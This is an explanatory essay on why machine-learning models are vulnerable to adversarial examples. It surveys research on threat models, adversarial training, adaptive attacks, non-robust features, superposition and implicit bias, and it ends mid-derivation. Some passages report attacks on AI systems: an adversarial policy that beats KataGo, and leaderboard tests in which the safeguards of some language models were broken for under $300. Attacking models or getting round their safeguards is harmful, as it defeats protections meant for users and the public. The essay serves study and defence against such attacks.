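# Are the robustness limits of machine learning inherent, or a product of how models are trained?

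## What is a robustness limit, and what would make one inherent?

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep giving right answers when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Most systems are much less robust than their ordinary performance suggests. An image classifier can match people on everyday photographs and still mislabel one that an attacker has altered too slightly for anyone to notice. A game program can beat every human champion and still lose to an opponent that has found a weakness in its play. A robustness limit is a ceiling on how well a system can do against such an attacker. Researchers have been running into these limits for more than a decade, and they disagree about whether the limits are inherent or come from how these systems are currently trained.

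The best-known image example comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, published in December 2013 by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They took photographs that AlexNet, then a leading network for recognising objects, labelled correctly, and searched by computer for the smallest change to each one that would produce a label of their choice. The altered pictures looked just like the originals; on average, a pixel changed by less than one per cent of the brightness range. AlexNet labelled every altered picture shown in the paper "ostrich". The team called such inputs adversarial examples. Other researchers had been fooling spam filters and malware detectors since at least 2004, but the 2013 paper demonstrated the problem in neural networks, and many more papers followed.

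Random noise does far less damage than changes chosen to mislead a network. On handwritten digits, a network still classified 51% of images correctly under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them, but it classified none correctly after chosen changes about a sixteenth as large. The chosen changes also carried over from one network to another. Examples built against one digit network misled a second network of a different size on 20.3% of images, while random noise of greater magnitude misled it on none. Some examples also fooled networks trained on a different set of images. So the fault cannot be an accident of one training run. It has to come from something the networks share, such as the task, the kind of data, the type of model or the training method.

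The program KataGo plays Go at a superhuman level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained another program solely to beat it, and that program won more than 97% of their games. It wins by steering KataGo into serious blunders, not by playing Go well, and human experts have learned to do the same without a computer's help.

### What researchers measure

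The ostriches and the lost Go games both fit a broad definition: an adversarial example is an input that an attacker has chosen or altered so that a model gets it wrong, though the right answer has not changed. Measurement needs something narrower. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, ask researchers to begin with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and may do. For images the usual version allows small changes only. As Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, set it out, an attack on an input $x$ with the right label $c^*$ succeeds if the attacker finds a change $\delta$ for which

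$$\arg\max_{c'} \; p(c' \mid x+\delta) \neq c^{*} \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon .$$

Here $p(c' \mid x+\delta)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the label $c'$ given the altered input. The left-hand condition means that the network now gives a wrong label the highest probability. The right-hand condition limits the size of the change to $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. The subscript $p$ determines the measure of size, and the most common choice, $p = \infty$, counts only the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255. Image files record brightness in 256 levels, so the attacker may change each value by up to eight levels.

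The budget reflects a judgement that small changes do not alter the right answer. With a big enough budget, an attacker could redraw a 3 as an 8, and then no classifier could satisfy the formula for both digits. A claim about a limit is therefore meaningful only for a stated budget. Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers are not limited to tiny pixel changes, but they argue that a model that fails this easy test will almost certainly fail harder, more realistic ones.

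Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right whatever an attacker does within the perturbation budget. The two can differ widely. Salvatore and colleagues report a standard network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0% robust accuracy.

Robust accuracy is also much harder to measure, because it depends on every allowed change to an image. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. If each can move up to eight steps either way, it has up to 17 possible values, which gives up to roughly $10^{3780}$ versions of a single image. Random sampling is unlikely to find rare failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure. Testers instead run several strong attacks and count an image as safe if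 all of them fail. An attack that nobody has thought of yet might succeed, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true one, and better attacks can only lower it. The 0% above is exact because accuracy can't go any lower, but a reported 70% could be too high.

### Training against an attacker, and testing the result

Ordinary training looks for the model settings, written $\theta$, that make the average error on the training data small. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that calculation. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem, which in the notation used above becomes

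$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_p \leq \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big] .$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For an input $x$ with the right answer $y$, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ within the budget that makes the loss $L$, a measure of the model's error, as large as possible. The trainer then adjusts $\theta$ to make that worst-case loss small on average over the data ($\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average). In practice, the computer alternates between the two. It changes a training image in several small steps that raise the loss, pulls the image back inside the budget if a step overshoots, and then updates the model on the altered image with its original label. If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no attack within the budget could work.

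The weak point is that nobody can carry out the inner search exactly. Mądry and colleagues ran theirs from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images and kept reaching nearly the same loss. They concluded that attacks of this type would rarely do much better, but acknowledged that isolated worse points might exist. The attacks used in training are therefore strong, but may not be the strongest possible.

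The same gap explains why so many defences looked good when published but later failed. People who test a new defence with existing attacks are using tools tuned against older defences. Gradient masking is the typical problem. Many attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change raises the model's error fastest. A defence can obscure the gradient so that these attacks fail, but the adversarial examples still exist and an attacker can find them another way.

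Only an adaptive attack exposes a defence that merely seems robust. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one designed after the defence is complete, by an adversary who knows how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works. Usually the closest anyone can get is to show that capable people tried hard to break the defence and failed. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) documents such attempts on thirteen published defences. The attackers read each paper for a likely weakness, built an attack around it, and used what went wrong to build a better one. The paper says that some of the thirteen techniques may improve robustness, but that only a strong adaptive evaluation could show it.

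### Four places a limit could come from

Suppose that a model's robust accuracy stays far below its clean accuracy whatever anyone tries. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, listed five, including the possibility that a robust classifier exists but runs too slowly to be useful. Neither list treats the network's architecture as a separate source, but it should be considered separately. We can therefore distinguish four sources: the task and its data, finite data or computation, the architecture, and the training objective and algorithm.

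A limit in the task would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. Examples of different classes would lie so close together that no rule could separate them by a comfortable margin. Mathematicians have constructed artificial tasks like this. Bubeck and colleagues acknowledge that the idea is harder to apply to photographs, because people seem to classify them robustly, with a low error rate.

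They suspect the obstacle is computation instead. They proved that for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to identify it given unlimited computing time, which counts against a shortage of data as the explanation. They then constructed a task that a very simple method learns easily when robustness isn't required. Learning the same task robustly takes an exponential number of steps for any algorithm that works from averages over the data, as most known learning methods do. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, reached a similar result from a standard assumption in cryptography.

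A network's architecture is how many units it has and how they connect. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, described tasks on which no simple classifier is robust but a more complex one, sometimes exponentially more complex, is. He suggested that the trade-off between robustness and accuracy seen in practice may come from the structure of current classifiers rather than from the tasks. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states its claim in its title. Convolutional networks are a family widely used for images.

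Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that a large enough network can represent practically any function, including a robust one, but standard training does not optimise for robustness. When they changed the objective so that a network also trained on altered digits, its error rate under a simple one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. They attributed the vulnerability to networks' nearly linear behaviour, which designers choose because it makes networks easy to train. They thought stronger optimisation methods might one day remove this conflict between ease of training and robustness.

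Calling a limit "inherent" is therefore uninformative unless the speaker says what is held fixed. Mądry and colleagues mention findings that suggest "an inherent weakness of deep learning models". That phrase fixes the type of model, so another type might not have the weakness. Bubeck and colleagues, in the cryptographic paper, write of "inherent computational hardness", which fixes the computing power and lets the model vary. Because the two claims hold different things fixed, one could be true and the other false.

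In board games, whether a weakness is inherent depends on what is held fixed. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that minimax, a method that looks ahead through every line of play, is provably optimal. People can use it to build a tic-tac-toe program that no opponent can exploit. On a computer of unlimited size, it would also play perfect Go, so KataGo's weakness is not inherent if only the rules of Go are held fixed. Minimax is far too slow to play Go on any real computer, and whether a program that runs in reasonable time could be free of such weaknesses is a separate question.

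### What would count as evidence

A limit in the task applies to every possible system, so a single robust system refutes it. Bubeck and colleagues give an example. Another team had trained networks to tell apart points on two spheres of different radius in a high-dimensional space, and found adversarial examples for most points. Yet a rule that measures each point's distance from the centre solves the task robustly, so the difficulty came from the networks and not the task.

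Failed defences prove much less, since each shows only that a particular method did not work. Gleave (2024), in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, put the number of papers on adversarial examples at 10,000, with no solution among them, which is reason to lose some hope. But the FAR.AI essay draws a comparison with cryptography, where codebreakers kept up with cipher designers for decades. Both sides in the Second World War read many of each other's messages, and DES, a cipher from 1975, was broken in 1999. AES, which became the standard in 2001, was still unbroken when the essay appeared. In 1950, an observer could have cited many failures as evidence that secure ciphers were impossible. The comparison is a little too favourable to machine learning, because cryptographers can design a problem that suits them, while machine learning researchers cannot change the objects their models have to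 recognise.

Hardness theorems have the opposite weakness. They prove that a limit can exist, but they do so for tasks that mathematicians built for the purpose. Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt that natural tasks are like that. They proved that any task in which an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn yields a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse and is a basic building block of cryptography. They would be very surprised if image recognition contained one. Their optimistic reading is that when a natural task has a robust classifier, there is also an efficient way to find it that hasn't been discovered yet. They acknowledge that their proof relies on a strict definition of "hard to learn", which weakens this inference.

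Robustness is also difficult to confirm. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound, so a system that survives today's attacks may fail against next year's. Refuting a limit requires a proof that no allowed change makes the system fail, or an exhaustive check, which is possible for a game as small as tic-tac-toe. Years of resistance to adaptive attackers would be weaker evidence, but may be all that anyone can get for large systems.

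### How hopeful researchers have been

In 2017 Mądry and colleagues wrote that secure neural networks were "within reach". Under the strongest attacks they ran, their best networks were 89% accurate on handwritten digits and 46% accurate on CIFAR-10. A year later Bubeck and colleagues compared the CIFAR-10 result with ordinary networks' accuracy of over 95% on unaltered images, and judged that the attackers were winning. In March 2026 Salvatore and colleagues found that networks were still far less robust than human vision. They argued that this will not change until training shrinks the enormous range of images that a network confidently classifies as, say, a cat.

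The FAR.AI essay, from March 2023, gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to remake the economy. It gave a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35% chance that they never would. These were subjective guesses, and "solved" meant only that attackers could not in practice exploit systems to catastrophic effect. A system that attackers could permanently trick into giving them 10% more in a trade would still count. The forecast depends little on any limit in the task itself. The 45% rests on the large amounts of money and automated research that would go into the problem once much of the world's output relied on vulnerable systems, and the 35% rests largely on the idea that attacks improve as fast as defences do.

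Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder, has since partly changed his mind. In October 2024 he called the balance "very offense dominated". In *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said that after a decade of scepticism he now thought defenders could have the advantage on one problem, stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long exchange. The interview followed FAR.AI's tests of four leading models, published that July in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300.

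The tests are weak evidence by the standard Carlini and colleagues set, because FAR.AI deliberately left out adaptive attacks and Gleave presents the result as a minimum that any model ought to meet. His better argument is that an attacker who wants detailed harmful instructions has to keep a model cooperating for thousands of words without any monitor noticing, while one who wants an image mislabeled as an ostrich needs only one wrong label. If he is right, defenders may be able to stop the first kind of attack long before the second.

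## Why would training for efficiency produce exploitable solutions?

One explanation of adversarial examples is that they are a by-product of efficiency. Training optimizes a model's average accuracy on the inputs it is likely to receive, and the model has a fixed number of units. Relying on cues that hold only for those inputs is often the most efficient way to score well. Training doesn't correct this reliance because the cues work on the training data. An attacker who searches for inputs on which the cues fail will then find some.

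Different people have argued for different steps, and the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others. "Cheap" can mean low average error, few units or little computation.

### The steps of the argument

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that because people usually train classifiers only to be accurate, a classifier will use any signal that improves accuracy, whether or not a person could see it. A tail or a pair of ears is "no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature". Efficiency here means low loss, so a network that ignored a reliable pattern invisible to people would be wasting data.

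The argument then adds that, among the cues that predict the answer, networks favour simple ones, meaning those that need few parameters or little computation to find and use. Researchers call this preference simplicity bias, and they call a cue a shortcut if it works on the test data but is not what the network was meant to learn. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, give the example of a moderately accurate network that has linked green backgrounds with frogs, and so labels a horse in a green picture "frog". Detecting green is much simpler than recognising a frog from any angle.

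In a 2018 exchange quoted in Zack M. Davis's *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano guessed that a network must be larger to classify every slightly altered photograph correctly than to get most of them right. If he is right, a designer who fixes a network's size and trains it only for average accuracy may make it too small to be robust.

The task with the two spheres shows the missing penalty most clearly. In one version that Davis describes, a network trained on a million points made no errors on ten million new ones. Its boundary between the spheres was an ellipsoid whose axes were mostly the wrong length, so it cut into one sphere or the other. The network therefore misclassified some points, but random sampling had never hit one. Average error was so close to zero that training had almost nothing left to correct.

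Finally, attacks take little computation. An attacker calculates the gradient in the same way as training does, but for the pixels instead of the parameters. Adversarial examples also often carry over from one network to another, so an attacker without access to the target can search for them on a substitute.

Roughly speaking, ordinary training rewards average performance and does not penalize exploitable solutions, and nobody disputes that attackers succeed against undefended networks. The open questions are whether ordinary data contain fragile cues that networks rely on, and whether using those cues takes fewer resources than using robust ones.

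### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues set out to answer the question about the data. They defined a feature $f$ as any function that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

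$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\cdot f(x)\,\big]\geq\rho \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\|\leq\varepsilon} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\geq\gamma .$$

A non-robust feature meets the left-hand condition for some positive $\rho$ but fails the right-hand one for every $\gamma\geq 0$. Suppose one feature measures +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. A cat still measures at least 0.9. A second feature, a faint texture, measures +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. It also separates the classes perfectly, and a network can multiply it by twenty to match the scale of the first, but the same attacker can push a cat's texture measurement down to −0.05, the value for a dog. Ordinary training takes account only of the left-hand condition, so it does not favor the more robust feature.

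The team then tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they recorded the activity in the last internal layer of an adversarially trained network, which the network uses to compute its label. They picked another image at random and changed its pixels over 1,000 steps until it produced nearly the same activity, then gave this new image the training image's label. Because the starting image was random, its other features had no connection with that label, so in principle only the features used by the robust network still predicted it.

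The team then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way. As a control, they built a similar set of pictures from an ordinary network. They tested everything on the original CIFAR-10 test images. Their budgets limit the square root of the summed squared pixel changes, so the figures are not comparable with those for the 8/255 budget.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, budget 0.5 |
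|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on the original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, on the original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, on images rebuilt from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the data raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from about 4% to 48%, still far below the accuracy from adversarial training.

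Another experiment kept the non-robust features and made everything else misleading. The team took each training image, chose a target class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. To a person, the new labels look wrong, with dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". Yet a network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

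In that version, the team chose the target class at random. In a stricter version, they followed a fixed rule, so every dog, for example, carried the label of the next class on the list. A network that learned from the visible animals would learn this rule and then get ordinary test images wrong. The trained network got 43.7% of them right, so it must have learned from the invisible changes. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

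The stricter version of the experiment is also the best evidence that networks prefer the invisible patterns. Both the visible animal and the invisible pattern predicted the label during training, and Engstrom and colleagues report that the networks relied more on the invisible pattern. The preference may be smaller in natural photographs, because the attack had strengthened the invisible patterns until they determined the label, and they may be weaker without it. But *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018) gives similar evidence for networks trained on unaltered images. It reports that the directions in which small changes do the most damage are the ones the networks use to classify.

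Fragility depends on the training data, since ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a partly robust network. If the algorithm or the architecture were enough to cause fragility whatever the data, that network should have been fragile too. Overfitting can't be the whole explanation either, because accidental patterns memorised from the training images would not help with new ones. The data also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the stricter mislabelled set, and those that learned most from it were also fooled most often by attacks on the original network, as expected if they pick up the same fragile patterns.

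Even so, the data are only part of the explanation. Ilyas and colleagues call the vulnerability "a fundamental consequence of the dominant supervised learning paradigm", which includes the training objective as well as the data, and Engstrom and colleagues explicitly deny claiming that it comes purely from the dataset. The robustness gained from the rebuilt images also depended on a network that had already gone through adversarial training. Ordinary training could produce a robust model once the data had been filtered, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it would have done so with the original photographs.

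### Objections to the experiments

The journal Distill published a set of comments on this work in August 2019. The most important, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019), constructed adversarial examples that fool one network but not others trained in the same way. A new network can't learn from these examples, as it could if they contained generally useful features. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the test, networks trained on such examples scored 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule, about the same as guessing. So some adversarial examples are bugs in a single network and don't reflect anything about the data.

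Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but argued that repairing the bugs would not be enough as long as useful fragile features remained. Crawford and colleagues have since measured how much bugs and features each contribute. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether an attack on the original also changed the copies' answers. With a budget of 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network barely affected the copies and so counted as bugs. With the usual budget of 8/255, only 0.2% did. Small attacks therefore often exploit bugs, but at the usual budget nearly all attacks exploit something that the copies share. Because the copies share a training method as well as data, this test alone can't show whether the shared weakness comes from the data or from the tendencies of gradient descent.

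Gabriel Goh raised a different concern, that when the target class is random, a slight alteration could carry traces of that class's visible features, and a network might learn from them. He found a small effect of this kind, but it can't explain the result in the fixed-rule version, where the visible features point strongly to the wrong answer.

Wallace (2019) objected in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that a new network trained on the mislabelled images might simply be copying the network that generated them, a process called distillation. The reply was that the result also holds when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one cannot be copying individual weights. It could still be copying features, but that is what Ilyas and colleagues say happens. I find the comparison with Nakkiran's examples even more convincing, because they match the original network's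 answers just as well, yet a new network learns nothing from them.

Two later studies cast more doubt on the idea that these features are in the data for any learner to find. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used the rebuilt images to train networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They then measured how well a simple classifier could work from what each network had learned, as a share of its accuracy after training on the original images. Across four training methods, the lowest result on CIFAR-10 was 79% for robust features and 31% for non-robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a particular way of learning. This fits the efficiency argument rather well, because it makes a fragile cue's usefulness depend on what training rewards. However, they took all their features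 from networks trained with labels, so the other methods may have fragile shortcuts of their own that this test would miss.

The other problem is that the rebuilt images confer little robustness under a harder test. At a perturbation size of 8/255, Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% robust accuracy for a network trained on them, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained one. They expected bugs to explain the gap, but found that most successful attacks used non-robust features, which the new network had formed while training on the supposedly clean images.

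Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) had already suggested how this could happen in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, proposing that non-robust features respond to small patterns that are usually entangled with larger, recognisable ones. If a network detects an ear from the fine texture along its edge, no one can filter out the texture without losing the ear. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the features depend on how a network processes its input as well as on the dataset. I think they are right, and that some of the responsibility therefore lies with the network and its training rather than the data.

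### Packing many features into few units

A network might also be fragile because of how it stores features, even if each feature is robust on its own. A layer with $n$ units can represent each feature as a direction in $n$-dimensional space, where at most $n$ directions can all be at right angles to one another. Because most features are absent from most images, a network can store many more than $n$ features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This arrangement, called superposition, is efficient because it fits more features into the same number of units.

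The price is interference. When one feature is active, every feature whose arrow overlaps with it registers a little as well. The false signal on a target feature is

$$\sum_i a_i\,\langle f_i, f_{\text{target}}\rangle ,$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and the bracket measures the overlap between two arrows, from 0 at right angles to 1 when they coincide.

Suppose the direction a network uses to represent "cat ear" overlaps by 0.1 with the directions of 50 unrelated features. In a normal picture, two of the 50 are present at full strength, so the ear feature wrongly registers 0.2. The network can learn to ignore anything below 0.3. An attacker then makes all 50 features faintly active, at 0.1 each. The false signal is 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the network detects an ear where there is none. Raising the ear feature itself by 0.1 would have left it below the threshold. To a person,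 the alteration would look like noise, because the 50 features have nothing in common except their overlap with the ear.

Elhage and colleagues suggested a link between feature packing and adversarial vulnerability in 2022, after demonstrating it in very small networks. Gorton and Lewis tested it more thoroughly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (August 2025). They trained 30 small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. The networks differed in how often each feature appeared, from always to one time in ten. Rarer features interfere with each other less often, so a network packs in more of them. Vulnerability rose with packing, except for a dip where the networks stored features in pairs that point in opposite directions. For one type of attack, the correlation was about 0.99.

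Gorton and Lewis then reversed the test by training the small networks against attacks. These networks stored fewer features, and in the pair they examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the adversarially trained one. Some of the adversarially trained networks were more robust than expected from their level of packing, so the arrangement of the overlaps probably matters as well as the amount.

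These small networks illustrate the whole efficiency argument. Gorton and Lewis describe ordinary training as keeping interference low on average and adversarial training as keeping it low in the worst case, though they offer this as an intuition and don't prove it. Training for average performance rewards a network for packing features into fewer units. Some rare combinations of those features interfere badly but barely affect the average, and an attacker can exploit them.

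The evidence for real networks is weaker, because nobody can measure superposition in them directly. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, a standard image network, trained against attacks of different sizes. For each version, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds the internal activity of the first from a small number of features. More superposition should make this activity harder to rebuild, and it was indeed easier to rebuild in the more robust versions. Adversarial images also activated more features than clean ones. At the last stage of the network, a strong attack raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351.

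Robust networks could be easier to rebuild because they have dropped their non-robust features and so have fewer features to rebuild, as Ilyas and colleagues would predict. Gorton and Lewis could not think of an explanation other than reduced superposition. A decisive experiment would reduce superposition in a real network without changing anything else, but they acknowledge that they have no way to do this. They claim only that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial vulnerability, and leave open whether it is the main one.

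### How much of image space counts as a cat

Training examples cover a tiny part of the space of possible images. Salvatore and colleagues measured what networks do with the rest. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images that the network assigns to the class with high confidence:

$$\{\,x\in[0,1]^D : p(c\mid x)>0.9\,\}.$$

For CIFAR-10, the number of dimensions $D$ is 3,072. To sample the set, they started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was more than 90% confident that it was, say, a cat. Then they estimated how many independent directions the samples vary in. Their main measure is the participation ratio,

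$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along direction $j$. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, $d$ is ten.

An ordinary network's manifold had about 3,060 of a possible 3,072 dimensions. Real photographs of a class had about 10, or about 20 when estimated from the distances between neighbouring samples. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so the network confidently classifies exponentially more images as cats than people would, and most of them look like static. Salvatore and colleagues call this exponential misalignment.

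One proposed explanation for adversarial examples is that the set of images a classifier labels "cat" extends in nearly every direction. Such a set passes close to every point, so a photograph of a dog always has an image nearby that the classifier labels "cat". In a simplified model that replaces the real set with an ellipsoid, the squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid fell from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid grew from a few dimensions to all 3,072. The squared distance between two random images is about 512.

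The result also holds for networks that aren't trained on a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, accepted images in more than 135,000 of 150,528 dimensions for "a photo of a bedroom", and in about as many for a string of random letters. This is good evidence for the missing penalty, since training on natural images leaves a network's outputs almost unconstrained on all other images.

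Across 18 networks with very different levels of robust accuracy, the more robust ones had manifolds of lower dimension, although nobody had trained them for that. Even the most robust networks had about 250 dimensions by the participation ratio and at least 150 by the neighbour method, compared with about 10 and 24 for photographs. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, a few classes had between 80 and 140 dimensions by the participation ratio, and samples from them looked recognisably like a horse, a dog or a deer. But a network with 43% robust accuracy still had between about 1,400 and 3,000 dimensions, depending on the class, so a network can evidently gain a lot of robustness while most of what it classifies as a cat still looks like noise.

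Part of the correlation may come from the method. If a network is fragile, a very small change to noise can make it confidently classify the result as a cat. The samples are then still almost pure noise, which varies in every direction, so the high dimension partly reflects the fact that small changes fool the network. The comparison with people is also indirect, because Salvatore and colleagues measured photographs, not the full range of images that people would accept as a cat. And since they compared existing networks, their results don't show whether shrinking a manifold would make a network robust or whether adversarial training causes both. They do have a fair point against the non-robust features account, because robust networks seem to compress the whole manifold rather than just ignore a few bad cues.

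### Is the fragile solution really the cheap one?

None of these studies compared the smallest robust network for a real task with the smallest accurate one. Ilyas and colleagues showed that networks use fragile features, but not that those features need less network capacity than robust ones. Gorton and Lewis come closest, because their small networks stored fewer features when they became robust. If superposition is also the main cause of fragility in large networks, making a network robust without enlarging it would always mean giving up some of the features that superposition lets it store. That is still a conjecture for ordinary image networks.

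Christiano thought that adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data, so on his view the weakness comes from limits that could be raised. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher he was answering, expected gradient descent to keep producing strange errors, which he called squiggles, that no realistic amount of extra computing power would remove. Looking back in 2024, Davis leaned towards Christiano but thought it might be too early to tell who was right.

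Training may produce exploitable solutions even without pressure for efficiency. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple two-class task on which many classifiers are perfectly accurate and one of them is also perfectly robust. Training with any standard loss leads to an accurate but fragile classifier, and only adversarial training finds the robust one. If many solutions fit the data equally well and most are fragile, an objective that favors none of them leaves robustness to depend on which solutions gradient descent tends to reach.

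## Does gradient descent pick fragile networks when robust ones exist?

Sometimes it does, and mathematicians have proved this for one family of simple problems. In these problems, a person can write down the weights of a robust network by hand, so neither the task nor the architecture rules robustness out. Yet ordinary training still produces a network that small changes to the input can fool, however much data it uses. This happens because of a property of the training algorithm called its implicit bias.

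### Many networks fit the data

A modern network usually has far more adjustable numbers than training examples, so a vast number of settings fit the examples perfectly. Vardi (2022) notes in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that most of these settings would do badly on new data. Yet gradient descent tends to reach ones that do well, even without a loss term that rewards simplicity. This tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit equally well is called implicit bias.

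Theorists best understand which solution gradient descent picks when the model is a linear classifier, which adds up its inputs with weights and answers according to whether the total is positive or negative. If one flat boundary separates two classes, infinitely many usually do. With the logistic loss, the usual one for two-class problems, gradient descent moves towards the boundary with the largest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training points. That boundary maximises the smallest change an attacker needs to make to flip an answer, so gradient descent favours robustness in linear classifiers, at least on the training data.

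Networks with more layers behave differently. The main result, by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li and by Ziwei Ji and Matus Telgarsky, covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every parameter by the same factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. It concerns gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once the loss is low enough, the parameters $\theta$ keep growing but their proportions settle down. The settled proportions satisfy the first-order conditions of this problem:

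$$\min_{\theta}\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,N_\theta(x_i)\geq 1 \ \text{ for every training example } i .$$

Here $N_\theta(x_i)$ is the network's output for example $x_i$, and $y_i$ is the correct label, $+1$ or $-1$. The problem is to find the smallest parameters that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. The first-order (KKT) conditions hold at every optimum but can also hold at other points, so training may end at a point that isn't optimal.

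Mathematicians also call this margin maximisation, but they measure the margin relative to the size of the parameters, not by how far an input must move before the answer changes. The two measures are equivalent for a linear classifier but can conflict for a network.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The training set has $d$ points in $d$ dimensions, all at right angles to one another and of length $\sqrt d$, half labelled $+1$ and half $-1$. The network has one hidden unit for each point. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the input, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU).

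In the first version, unit $j$ has weights $2x_j/d$ and a constant of $-1$. The constant acts as a threshold that keeps the unit at zero unless the input strongly resembles $x_j$. Flipping an answer takes a change of length at least $\sqrt d/2$, which is 50 when $d$ is 10,000. In the second version, the weights are half as large and the constant is zero. This gives every training point the same score with smaller parameters, so it is the better solution to the problem above. But without a threshold, each unit responds even when the input only slightly resembles its training point. An attacker who adds a small multiple of every point from the other class can flip an answer with a change of length $2\sqrt2$, or about 2.8, however large $d$ is.

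### A worked example with a hundred clusters

Real datasets contain many examples of each kind of thing, so a better model has clusters instead of single points. Suppose there are $k$ clusters, each belonging to one of two classes, and their centres $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are again at right angles and of length $\sqrt d$. For example, let the clusters be 100 breeds, 50 of cat and 50 of dog, in $d = 10{,}000$ dimensions. The training labels give only the species.

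The simplest way to tell cats from dogs is to add up all the centres, with a plus sign for cats and a minus sign for dogs, and to see which way the input points:

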